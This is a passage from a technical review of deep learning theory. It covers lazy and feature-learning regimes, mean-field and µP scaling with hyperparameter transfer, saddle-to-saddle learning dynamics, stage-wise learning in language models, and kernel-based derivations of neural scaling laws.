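Chizat and colleagues then trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with $\alpha$ ranging from 1 to $10^7$. Accuracy dropped sharply as $\alpha$ grew and then levelled off. They also compared ordinary training with training at $\alpha=10^7$ in wider networks. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for a wide VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a wide residual network. At $\alpha=10^7$, the wide VGG-11's neurons were active on the same inputs before and after training.

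These drops exaggerate how much accuracy a network loses when its features are fixed. The two lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images correctly, because their linearised problems were so badly conditioned that gradient descent made little progress. Other fixed-feature methods reached 82% to 84% accuracy on the same dataset. The experiment is good evidence that output scale alone can switch a network between regimes, but weaker evidence about how well each regime generalises.

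A smaller experiment in the same paper tests generalisation more cleanly. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons labels random points in 100 dimensions, and a wider "student" network learns from these labels. With a factor of $1/\sqrt N$, the student's test loss grew as the student widened, while with $1/N$ it stayed near zero. Simon and colleagues reran the experiment with 200 student neurons in two dimensions, where one can watch the weights move. At $\alpha=0.1$, the student neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three teacher neurons. At $\alpha=30$, they hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

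### A background that all the neurons create

When the features move, the linear equations of the previous section no longer apply. A different simplification replaces them. Write $\phi(x;w)$ for the contribution of a neuron whose weights, incoming and outgoing, are $w$. With the factor $1/N$ and the larger learning rate, gradient flow on the squared loss gives

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\sum_i \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla_w\phi(x_i;w_j), \qquad f(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \phi(x;w_j)$$

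The other neurons affect neuron $j$ only through the network's output $f$. Deleting one neuron out of 10,000 changes $f$ by about 0.0001, so one can treat $f$ as a fixed background when analysing a single neuron. But $f$ is also the average of all the neurons, so a solution must be self-consistent, meaning that the neurons' responses to $f$ must average to $f$. Similarly, a single buyer takes a market price as given, although all the buyers and sellers together set it.

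As $N$ goes to infinity, the list of neurons becomes a probability distribution over $w$. The starting weights are random, but the distribution evolves deterministically. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen developed this description in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018). Chizat and Bach, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos also developed it at around the same time. Chizat and Bach proved that gradient flow in this limit converges to the lowest possible loss if the starting weights are diverse enough. Unlike the convergence proofs for the lazy regime, their proof covers networks whose neurons move far from where they started.

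In *Mean field sequence* (2026), Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan tested self-consistency directly. They trained a wide two-layer network on a target with two input coordinates, so that each hidden neuron's incoming weights are a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape. They then froze this network as the background and trained 2,048 new neurons from random starting weights. Each new neuron trained alone to fit the difference between the target and the frozen network's output. Together the new neurons formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a similar loss to the frozen one. When they used a background closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not match that background.

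The neurons could coordinate only through the background, so the background must have contained enough information to produce the whole shape. However, the match is mainly visual, and two-layer networks are the easiest case. A harder test is to calculate the distribution of the weights in advance. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel did this for modular addition, which a later section covers in detail.

### Deep networks

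For a few years, the mean-field theory applied only to networks with one hidden layer. In a deep network, each layer's neurons respond to the layers before and after them, and all of these change at once. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied both the width and the output scale of deep networks and observed the same two regimes. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, explain why with one formula. Start from the scaling of the previous section, in which every layer divides its sums by $\sqrt N$, and multiply the final output by $\alpha$. If the learning rate grows as $1/\alpha^2$ to keep training at the same speed, one step changes the input to each hidden neuron by about

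$$\Delta h \sim \frac{1}{\alpha\sqrt N}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is 0.01 at a width of 10,000 and tends to zero as the network widens. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt N$, it is about 1 at every width.

Bordelon and Pehlevan worked out the resulting limit in 2022 using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics for systems whose parts keep changing in response to one another. The background now consists of averages over each layer's neurons. One of them measures how similarly layer $\ell$ represents two training inputs:

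$$H^\ell(x,x') = \frac1N\, h^\ell(x)\cdot h^\ell(x')$$

These averages determine how a typical neuron in each layer develops, and the neurons' behaviour in turn determines the averages. Solving for both together gives the learned representations without training a network. In a five-layer linear network (one with no nonlinear function) trained on two classes of CIFAR-10, the solution captured how the representations changed during training, which the tangent kernel theory cannot do.

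But the calculation is much harder than the kernel theory's three steps. It requires solving equations with an unknown for every pair of training examples in every layer, and 50,000 images have more than a billion pairs.

### Choosing scalings for every layer

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs papers give a more general treatment. According to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, they grew out of work at Google Brain on how signals pass through random deep networks. A tensor program expresses all of training, including the gradient calculations and weight updates, as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions applied to one coordinate at a time. One can then follow the distribution of the coordinates through the sequence as the width goes to infinity. The method covers most common architectures.

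Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, used it to classify the possible limits. They allowed each layer's multiplier, starting weights and learning rate to scale as any power of the width. Under some of these schemes training diverges, and under others the function the network computes never changes. They proved that every remaining scheme leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. Both the tangent kernel's scaling and the standard scaling used in practice lead to fixed kernels. Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, extended the classification to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, for which a nonlinear counterpart replaces the kernel. They also noted that pretraining is useless in this regime because it doesn't change the features. The gains from pretraining that Wei and colleagues measured must therefore come from outside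 this regime.

The scheme that Yang and Hu recommended is the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. It changes every layer as much as possible without letting training blow up. One can find the right scalings by counting terms. Adam rescales gradients so that each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, and the argument for a transformer (the architecture behind language models) goes like this:

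1. A hidden neuron's input is a sum of $N$ terms. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows as $\sqrt N$. To keep it at a constant size, the starting weights must shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.
2. Weight updates are not random. They line up with the activations that produced them, so their $N$ effects add up instead of cancelling. The learning rate must therefore shrink as $1/N$.
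3. The embedding layer, which looks up a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, involves no sum over the width. Its learning rate should stay the same.
4. At the output, the starting weights shrink as $1/N$, which has the same effect as dividing the sum by $N$ in a two-layer network.

*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) identifies four differences between µP and standard practice for transformers trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The table shows what each scheme requires when the width grows sixteenfold, for example from 128 to 2,048. The last row is about a constant in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text.

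| | Standard | µP |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, hidden and output layers | divide by 16 | divide by 16 |
| Learning rate, embedding layer | divide by 16 | no change |
| Learning rate, normalisation layers | divide by 16 | no change |
| Starting weights, output layer | divide by 4 | divide by 16 |
| Divisor for attention scores with head size $d$ | $\sqrt d$ | $d$ |

Networks of practical width approach the µP limit. When Atanasov and colleagues widened a convolutional network from a starting width of 64, its test loss on CIFAR-10 rose under the tangent kernel's scaling and fell under µP. In larger µP experiments on CIFAR-5m, ImageNet and a collection of Wikipedia text, sufficiently wide networks had nearly the same loss curves, outputs on individual test examples and internal representations. Widening a network helped more than averaging the outputs of several narrower ones, so noise from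 the random starting weights cannot explain all of the remaining gap.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

If training looks much the same at every width, the best learning rate should be much the same too, and engineers can search for it on a small model. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) gave the best-known demonstration. It tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the resulting settings to train a 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. Overall, the large model performed about as well as the original GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, it scored 72.0% without examples in the prompt, while a rerun with the original settings scored 66.7% and the 13-billion-weight GPT-3 scored 70.9%. It did worse than the rerun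 on LAMBADA, a word prediction test, when the prompt included a few examples (74.7% against 77.1%). The tuned model also used a different form of attention from the original GPT-3, so the settings may not account for the whole gain.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, later proved for the much simpler case of deep linear networks that the best learning rate under μP converges to a non-zero constant as the width grows. Under standard scaling, it approaches zero.

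Transfer is useful only if the best learning rate converges quickly enough as width grows. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025) worked out how quickly in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*. Near the best learning rate, the loss curve is roughly a parabola, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error. If the loss at width $N$ is about $N^{-a}$ above its infinite-width value, and the best learning rate is about $N^{-b}$ from its limit, then tuning a small model beats tuning the large one directly, for the same total compute, exactly when $b > a/2$.

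In experiments with small Llama-style transformers, the loss gap shrank as $N^{-0.52}$, so the learning rate's error had to shrink faster than $N^{-0.26}$, and it appeared to do so easily. The best learning rate at width 128 was nearly the best at width 2,048, although the wider model had a much lower loss.

To explain this, Ghosh and colleagues split each weight update into directions and ranked them by how much they changed the loss. The top 60 directions in each layer accounted for most of the improvement, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider models but were less sensitive to the learning rate. The top directions therefore determine the best learning rate, and a narrow model already has them. In a separate test on images, the top directions corresponded to easy examples and the rest to hard ones. This evidence is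 qualitative because measuring the convergence rates precisely in realistic models would take too much computation.

The explanation also suggests where transfer should fail. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer µP networks to tell whether a random point in 64 dimensions lies inside or outside a ball, a task that needs a very wide network. The best learning rate kept changing as width grew, and transfer had no clear advantage over direct tuning. For transformers trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that spreads each update over many directions, the learning rate chosen at width 128 was noticeably far from the best rate for the widest models.

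Kalra and Barkeshli point out that the derivation of µP holds the number of training steps fixed as the width goes to infinity, whereas in compute-efficient training the number of steps grows as the square of the width. The derivation also assumes that updates line up fully with activations, which they never do. To find out why µP works anyway, they trained transformers of up to about a billion weights with all 16 combinations of the four differences in the table. Correcting only the embedding layer's learning rate made standard scaling match µP on all their measures of transfer. Lowering that layer's learning rate in µP brought back the instabilities of standard scaling. They ran each configuration once, on a single dataset, so the smaller effects are uncertain. But successful transfer in language models is weak evidence for the full theory, because a single correction produces most of it.

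According to research reviewed in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), transfer under µP works mainly early in training, and extending it also requires adjusting weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training.

As with width, there are two natural ways to scale a residual network with depth. Each of the $L$ layers adds something to a running total, which would grow as $\sqrt L$ if the additions were random and as $L$ if they lined up. Simon and colleagues describe the limits that come from dividing each layer's contribution by one of these factors. Dividing by $L$ makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by $\sqrt L$ makes it wander like a diffusing particle. Transformers trained under the two schemes reach qualitatively different solutions, and it isn't clear which limit is more relevant. Atanasov and colleagues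 found that learning rates transferred across both width and depth in their experiments. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about transfer across depth, and presents a rescaled version of one transformer design whose learning rate transfers where the original's does not.

### What the features are

With µP, one can predict that training will remain stable, that features will change by a similar amount at any width, and often that training settings will transfer between widths. But which features a network learns depends on the data, and predicting them requires solving the equations of the limit for each task. Researchers have done this for deep linear networks, modular addition and some targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. In the last case, the first layer's weights grow along the relevant directions, which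 is how a network can learn Abbe and colleagues' staircase targets from so few examples. Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni have also linked what infinitely wide mean-field networks can learn to what finite ones can, as discussed in a later section.

A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* doubted that µP could lead to any safety-relevant understanding, calling it "just solving for the values of the parameters that keep activation magnitudes stable". The counting argument above supports this description, since it needs no tensor programs. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) reduces µP to a single rule: the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector should be about $\sqrt{\text{outputs}/\text{inputs}}$, and so should the largest factor for the matrix's update. The heavier mathematics is still needed to prove that a limit exists and that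 no stable scheme falls between the two regimes.

The post's author agreed that µP by itself is not relevant to safety, but valued it as a concrete success in a field with few others. That seems right. The choice of regime affects which solution a network finds, as the teacher and student experiments show, but µP only ensures that features can change. In the example of cows photographed on grass, µP gives the same learning rate whether the network learns to detect the cows or the grass.

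## Predicting the order in which things are learned

When a feature-learning network starts from very small weights, it tends to learn a task in pieces. The loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, then goes flat again. For the simplest such network, one can solve the training equations exactly and calculate when it will learn each piece.

### A two-layer linear network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied linear networks. A two-layer linear network computes $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, which is linear in the input, but its training is nonlinear because the two weight matrices are multiplied together.

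Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. What the network learns then depends only on the correlations between inputs and outputs. A singular value decomposition splits these correlations into components, each pairing one input pattern with one output pattern. The strength $s$ of a component measures how strongly its two patterns vary together. In a table of species and their properties, a strong component might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

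Let $a$ and $b$ be the weights that carry one component through the first and second layers, so that the network has learned it with strength $u=ab$. Under gradient flow,

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, these combine into

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s-u)$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $u$, and it stops when $u$ reaches $s$. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at $u_0$:

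$$u(t) = \frac{s}{1+\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}\,e^{-2st/\tau}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

$t_{1/2}$ is the time at which the network has learned half of the component's strength. With $u_0=0.001$, $t_{1/2}$ is about $1.3\tau$ for a component of strength 3 and $3.5\tau$ for one of strength 1. The table is for a network trained on both components, with loss $\tfrac12\sum(s-u)^2$.

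| Time | Learned strength, $s=3$ | Learned strength, $s=1$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| $1\tau$ | 0.36 | 0.01 | 3.99 |
| $2\tau$ | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| $3\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| $4\tau$ | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

Smaller starting weights separate the two stages further. If $u_0$ is one millionth, the half-way times grow to $2.5\tau$ and $6.9\tau$, but the rises from 10% to 90% of full strength still take $0.7\tau$ and $2.2\tau$. As $u_0$ goes to zero, the waits become much longer than the rises, and the loss curve turns into a staircase. A single-layer network instead follows $\tau\,du/dt = s-u$, so it reaches half strength on every component at the same time.

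Besides whitened inputs, the exact solution requires starting weights that are aligned with the components, so that each component passes through the hidden layer along its own direction and doesn't interfere with the others. Ordinary random weights aren't aligned this way, so Saxe and colleagues trained networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns, whose properties they had generated from a branching tree. The learning curves were close to the formula, with some delay because the components competed. A network with a tanh nonlinearity (a smooth S-shaped function) also followed the curves fairly well, but Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this probably depends on the problem.

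This order may help networks generalise. Noise in the data tends to produce weak components, so if training stops early, the network will have learned most of the signal and little of the noise. Simon and colleagues report that greater depth, noisier batches and a penalty on large weights all strengthen the bias towards strong components.

### Passages between saddle points

On a plateau, the gradient is close to zero because the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is exactly zero but the loss still decreases in some directions, as at a mountain pass. The example above has one saddle where all weights are zero and another where the network has learned the strong component completely and the weak one not at all. A network with small starting weights begins near the first saddle. The weights grow fastest in the direction of the strong component, so the network leaves in that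 direction, passes close to the second saddle, and ends at the minimum.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, showed why many other networks have a similar series of saddles. If we take the best possible network with one hidden neuron and add a second neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the output does not change. The gradient of each new weight is also zero, because it can only be non-zero if some of the neuron's other weights are. The larger network therefore stays at the best one-neuron solution, even if two neurons could do much better. The same argument works for attention heads and for the kernels of a convolutional network (the small filters it slides across an image). Each plateau then corresponds to a solution that a smaller network could express, and each drop in loss happens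 when the network starts using one or a few more units.

What causes the delay between drops depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the delay comes from differences in strength between components of the data. In linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, it comes from differences between the heads' starting weights. A head's growth resembles $dv/dt=v^2$, so a small initial difference between heads becomes large. If two heads start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

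This difference leads to testable predictions. Adding heads makes the largest starting values more similar, so it should shorten the plateaus in linear self-attention, while adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect. Giving all components equal strength should remove every plateau but the first from a linear network, but only shorten those in linear self-attention. Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed these predictions in simulations.

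The theory doesn't cover networks with large random starting weights, which generally learn without visiting saddles, and it probably fails for two-layer tanh networks. Its analysis of the dynamics is limited to two layers. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how training leaves the first saddle in deeper networks. Along the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any other, so at least twice any other in the sixteenth layer. Deep layers therefore also begin with a bias towards few components.

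### How many coordinates at once

Many theorists study nonlinear targets that depend on the input only through a few directions. These are called multi-index targets, or single-index targets if there is just one direction. The staircase $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ from an earlier section is a multi-index target. A network needs more examples to learn the product $z_1z_2z_3$ alone than to learn the staircase.

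Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, proposed a formula for how many more. For inputs made of random signs, write the target as a sum of products of coordinates. Put the products in a sequence and count how many new coordinates each one introduces. The leap complexity is the largest of these counts, for the sequence that makes it as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1 and the single product has leap 3. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of SGD steps is

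$$d^{\,\max(\text{Leap}-1,\;1)}$$

Each step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps is also the sample complexity. The exponent comes from how weak the gradient is at the start. For a product of $k$ unknown coordinates, the signal that points towards any one of them is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$. Averaging over $n$ examples reduces the noise in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so detecting the signal takes about $d^{k-1}$ examples. Once the network has found some of the coordinates, products that contain them become easier to learn.

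The table applies the formula to three targets of degree six in 100 dimensions.

| Target | Leap | Trained network | Any kernel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 6 | $10^{10}$ examples | $10^{12}$ |
| $z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 3 | $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2 + \dots + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5z_6$ | 1 | 100 | $10^{12}$ |

For Gaussian inputs, a similar definition of leap uses Hermite polynomials and counts repeated powers of a coordinate separately. So $z^2-1$ has leap 2 and $z^3-3z$ has leap 3, although each target depends on only one direction.

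Abbe and colleagues tested the formula on a target with four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. Each product contains the one before, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. They trained a two-layer network of 300 neurons on 100-dimensional inputs. The loss fell in four stages, which took roughly $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$ steps, as the formula predicts.

The general formula is a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for certain nested products of Gaussian inputs, using a modified SGD that trains the two layers one after the other and limits the size of the weights. They also expect a network to need fewer examples if it sees each one several times. A more serious practical limitation is the assumption that inputs have no preferred directions. Ghorbani and colleagues found that photographs have informative high-variance directions, so counting coordinates alone would overestimate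 the difficulty.

### Alternating gradient flows

Leap complexity gives the length of a plateau only as a power of $d$. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for calculating the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in two-layer networks with very small starting weights. The procedure divides the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to matter. All the neurons start dormant, and the procedure then alternates between two steps.

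1. The active neurons hold still, which fixes the remaining error $r(x)$. Each dormant neuron has a utility, $\mathbb{E}[f_i(x)\cdot r(x)]$, which measures how well its output $f_i$ matches that error. The neuron turns towards the direction of highest utility and grows at a rate that depends on the utility. The first to reach a size of about 1 becomes active, which sets the time of the next drop.

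2. The active neurons, now including the new one, adjust together until the loss stops falling. This sets the size of the drop and leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons.

For a linear network, the highest utility is half the strength of the strongest component that the network hasn't learned. The procedure therefore reproduces the strongest-first order of Saxe and colleagues, without requiring whitened inputs. Kunin and colleagues also applied it to linear attention trained to do linear regression from examples in its input, where it predicts that the heads learn the input's principal directions one at a time, from highest variance to lowest. In networks trained on modular addition, it predicts the order in which waves of different frequencies appear. Simulations closely matched the predictions in all these cases.

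The proof that the procedure becomes exact covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own pair of weights and doesn't mix with the others. For other networks, the evidence is a mixture of partial proofs, conjecture and simulation, all limited to two layers. The procedure also needs the target function as an input, so it's better at explaining how a network learns a known task than at predicting how it will learn an unfamiliar one.

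### The optimiser can reverse the order

Gradient descent learns strong components first because their gradients are larger. Muon, the optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, removes this advantage by making all the singular values of each update roughly equal. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon in two-layer linear networks. Each layer's share of a component grows at a constant rate, so $u$ grows as $t^2$ and reaches strength $s$ at a time proportional to $\sqrt s$. With this version of Muon, the weak component in the earlier example finishes first, at time 1, and the strong one finishes at time 1.7.

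Changing the optimiser can affect generalisation. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven sources of input and seven of output, connected through one shared hidden layer. Each input source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is the same for every pairing of an input source with an output. They trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairs. With SGD, it was also correct on the other 35. With simplified Muon, it fitted the training pairs just as well but failed on most of the rest, because it had memorised each pair separately instead of learning the structure they share.

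Learning the strongest component first isn't always an advantage, though. Another experiment added a pixel to each handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied mostly on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to become the dominant feature. Predicting the order therefore requires knowing the optimiser as well as the data.

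### Stages in language models

Language models also learn in a fairly regular order. They learn to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in a text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarises five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. It then forms attention heads that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, an induction head raises the probability of B. The main change in the fifth stage is unknown.

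*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) presents this sequence and Saxe's result as examples of one principle, that networks learn the deeper patterns in their data first. This is an analogy, and making it a prediction would require calculating the strength of each pattern from the text and showing that the stages follow in order of strength. It is also unclear which patterns should count as simple. In experiments with artificial grammars, *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found that models learned the most abstract word categories first and the finer distinctions within them later. This resembles Saxe's broad-to-narrow order but differs from the progression from short patterns to long ones.

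The closest link between theory and these stages comes from artificial sequences in which each token depends on the previous few. Each sequence has its own random rules, so the model must infer them from the earlier tokens in that sequence. Edelman and colleagues found in 2024 that small transformers trained on these sequences first treat all tokens as equally likely, then base their predictions on how often each token has occurred, and later on which token tends to follow which.

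Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, explain why training stalls at these stages. Suppose a model makes the best predictions possible from the last token alone, and a small change to any weight would also alter those predictions only according to the last token. The errors it makes by ignoring earlier tokens then cancel on average, so they produce no gradient. They constructed such solutions in a simplified two-layer transformer and proved that the gradient there approaches zero as sequence length and weight size go to infinity. When each token depended on the previous three, the plateaus in the measured loss matched the losses of solutions that use fewer previous tokens.

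That predicts the heights of the plateaus, but not how long they last. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) gives a reason for the order in which things are learned early in training. When the initial weights are small, the query and key weights, which determine how much attention each token gets, hardly change in the first stage while other weights grow. Attention is therefore spread almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so the model's predictions can depend on which tokens occurred but not on their order.

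The timing of one stage in real language models is quite predictable, but without any help from these theories. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (sequences per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per sequence). They fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads form:

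$$U \approx \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

Nobody has derived these exponents from the theory of saddles. Gradient flow has no batch size, so it cannot explain why the heads form earlier with larger batches. The linear attention result that more heads shorten the plateaus would also suggest that model size has some effect. The settings differ too much for these mismatches to refute the theory or for the similar-looking plateaus to support it.

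Even a sudden drop in a language model's loss may not mean that the model has moved from one saddle to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect. Most loss curves for large models are smooth, but Kunin and colleagues suggest that a smooth curve could be the sum of very many small drops.

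## Predicting scaling laws from joint limits of data and size

As neural networks get bigger and train on more data, their test loss usually falls along a smooth curve. Engineers fit this curve with a scaling law, a sum of power laws such as

$$L = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_N}} + \frac{B}{D^{\alpha_D}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training examples, or of tokens for a language model. $L_0$ is the loss that remains however large $N$ and $D$ become, since even a perfect model could not predict every next word. The exponents determine how much increasing $N$ or $D$ reduces the loss. If $\alpha_D=0.3$, ten times as much data halves the last term.

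*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) quotes two estimates of $\alpha_D$ for Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained in 2022 to study this trade-off. The original paper gave 0.28 and a reanalysis gave 0.37. Both come from fitting curves to finished training runs. A theory should predict the exponents before training, and Simon and colleagues list this among the field's open problems.

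### Why the data has to grow too

The infinite-width limits in earlier sections keep the training set fixed, so as the network widens, its test loss levels off at a value that depends on the data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) worked out how the loss approaches that value in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. A finite network's predictions vary around those of the infinite one with a variance proportional to 1/width, so its loss differs from the final value by a term proportional to 1/width. They found this exponent of 1 in experiments with several architectures and datasets. But because it is the same for all data, it cannot explain measured scaling laws, whose exponents mostly lie between 0 and 1 and vary between datasets.

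Those smaller exponents appear when there is so much data that the size of the model limits the loss. In practice, neither resource is unlimited. The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, so a bigger model leaves less budget for data. If both exponents equal $\alpha$, the lowest loss for a given amount of compute comes at

$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

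which is the same ratio for every budget. (If the exponents differ, the best ratio changes slowly with scale.) To describe this kind of training, theorists take a joint limit, in which $N$ and $D$ go to infinity together and their ratio stays fixed. The derivation of the ideal gas law does something similar, because the number of molecules and the volume grow together at a fixed density.

### A solvable case

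The simplest theory that produces scaling laws is the eigenmode formula for kernel regression, applied to a kernel and target that both follow power laws. Suppose the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$, with $a>1$, the squared target weights are $v_i^2 = i^{-b}$, and there are $n$ training examples with no label noise.

1. The threshold $\kappa$ falls in proportion to $n^{-a}$. Modes with eigenvalues above it are roughly the first $n$, so $n$ examples are enough to learn about $n$ modes.
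2. The regression misses nearly all of the later modes. Their total squared weight is $\sum_{i>n} i^{-b}$, which is about $n^{-(b-1)}/(b-1)$.
3. It also misses a fraction of about $(i/n)^a$ of each earlier mode. Squaring this and multiplying by $i^{-b}$ gives a total of $n^{-2a}\sum_{i<n} i^{2a-b}$. If $b-1$ is below $2a$, the modes near $n$ dominate this sum and the result is again proportional to $n^{-(b-1)}$. If $b-1$ is above $2a$, the first few modes dominate and the error falls only as $n^{-2a}$.
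4. The factor that accounts for variation between training sets approaches a constant, $a$, so it does not affect the exponent.

The error therefore falls as $n^{-(b-1)}$ as long as $b-1$ is less than $2a$. With $b=1.3$, ten times as much data multiplies the error by $10^{-0.3}$, or about one half. Cutting the error to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times as much data.

Model size also limits accuracy. A model with $N$ parameters can represent only about $N$ modes, so even with unlimited data its error is proportional to $N^{-(b-1)}$. Adding this to the error from limited data roughly approximates the total error. The table shows this sum for $b=1.3$, with both constants set to 1.

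| Examples $n$ | Parameters $N$ | Error $n^{-0.3}+N^{-0.3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.126 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.079 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 0.067 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.063 |

Making the model 10,000 times larger helps less than increasing the numbers of parameters and examples tenfold each, because limited data still contributes an error of 0.063. The approximation assumes a suitable ridge penalty. Without one, models with about as many parameters as examples would be at the peak of double descent.

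Training time can also limit performance. Gradient descent learns each mode at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so by time $t$ it has learned about $t^{1/a}$ modes, and the error falls as $t^{-r}$, where $r=(b-1)/a$.

### How learning features changes the exponent

This calculation is for fixed features. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that a model of this kind captured how linearised networks scale, but missed the faster improvement of networks that learn features. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the model by letting training change how strongly each feature counts. They found that the exponent for training time improves only on hard tasks, those with $r<1$:

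$$t^{-r} \quad\text{becomes}\quad t^{-2r/(1+r)}$$

On a hard task, no finite set of weights on the original features can fit the target exactly. The kernel therefore keeps growing during training, which speeds up the learning of later modes. With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.3$, the exponent for training time rises from 0.2 to 0.33, so training ten times longer cuts the error to 46% of its previous value instead of 63%. On easier tasks, the error may be lower but this exponent stays the same. The exponent for model size doesn't change on any task, because training in this model can only reweight the initial features.

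Bordelon and colleagues tested the prediction on ordinary nonlinear networks. It was accurate for functions on a circle and for MNIST-1M, an enlarged set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M the loss followed the prediction at first, then fell faster, perhaps because the network was creating features outside the span of its initial ones. Every training step used fresh examples, so a longer run also meant more data. The faster fall therefore helps explain why Vyas and colleagues measured larger exponents for trained networks than for their kernels.

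### Where the exponents come from

In the solvable case, $a$ and $b$ are inputs. Several theories try to explain why real data would give one exponent and not another.

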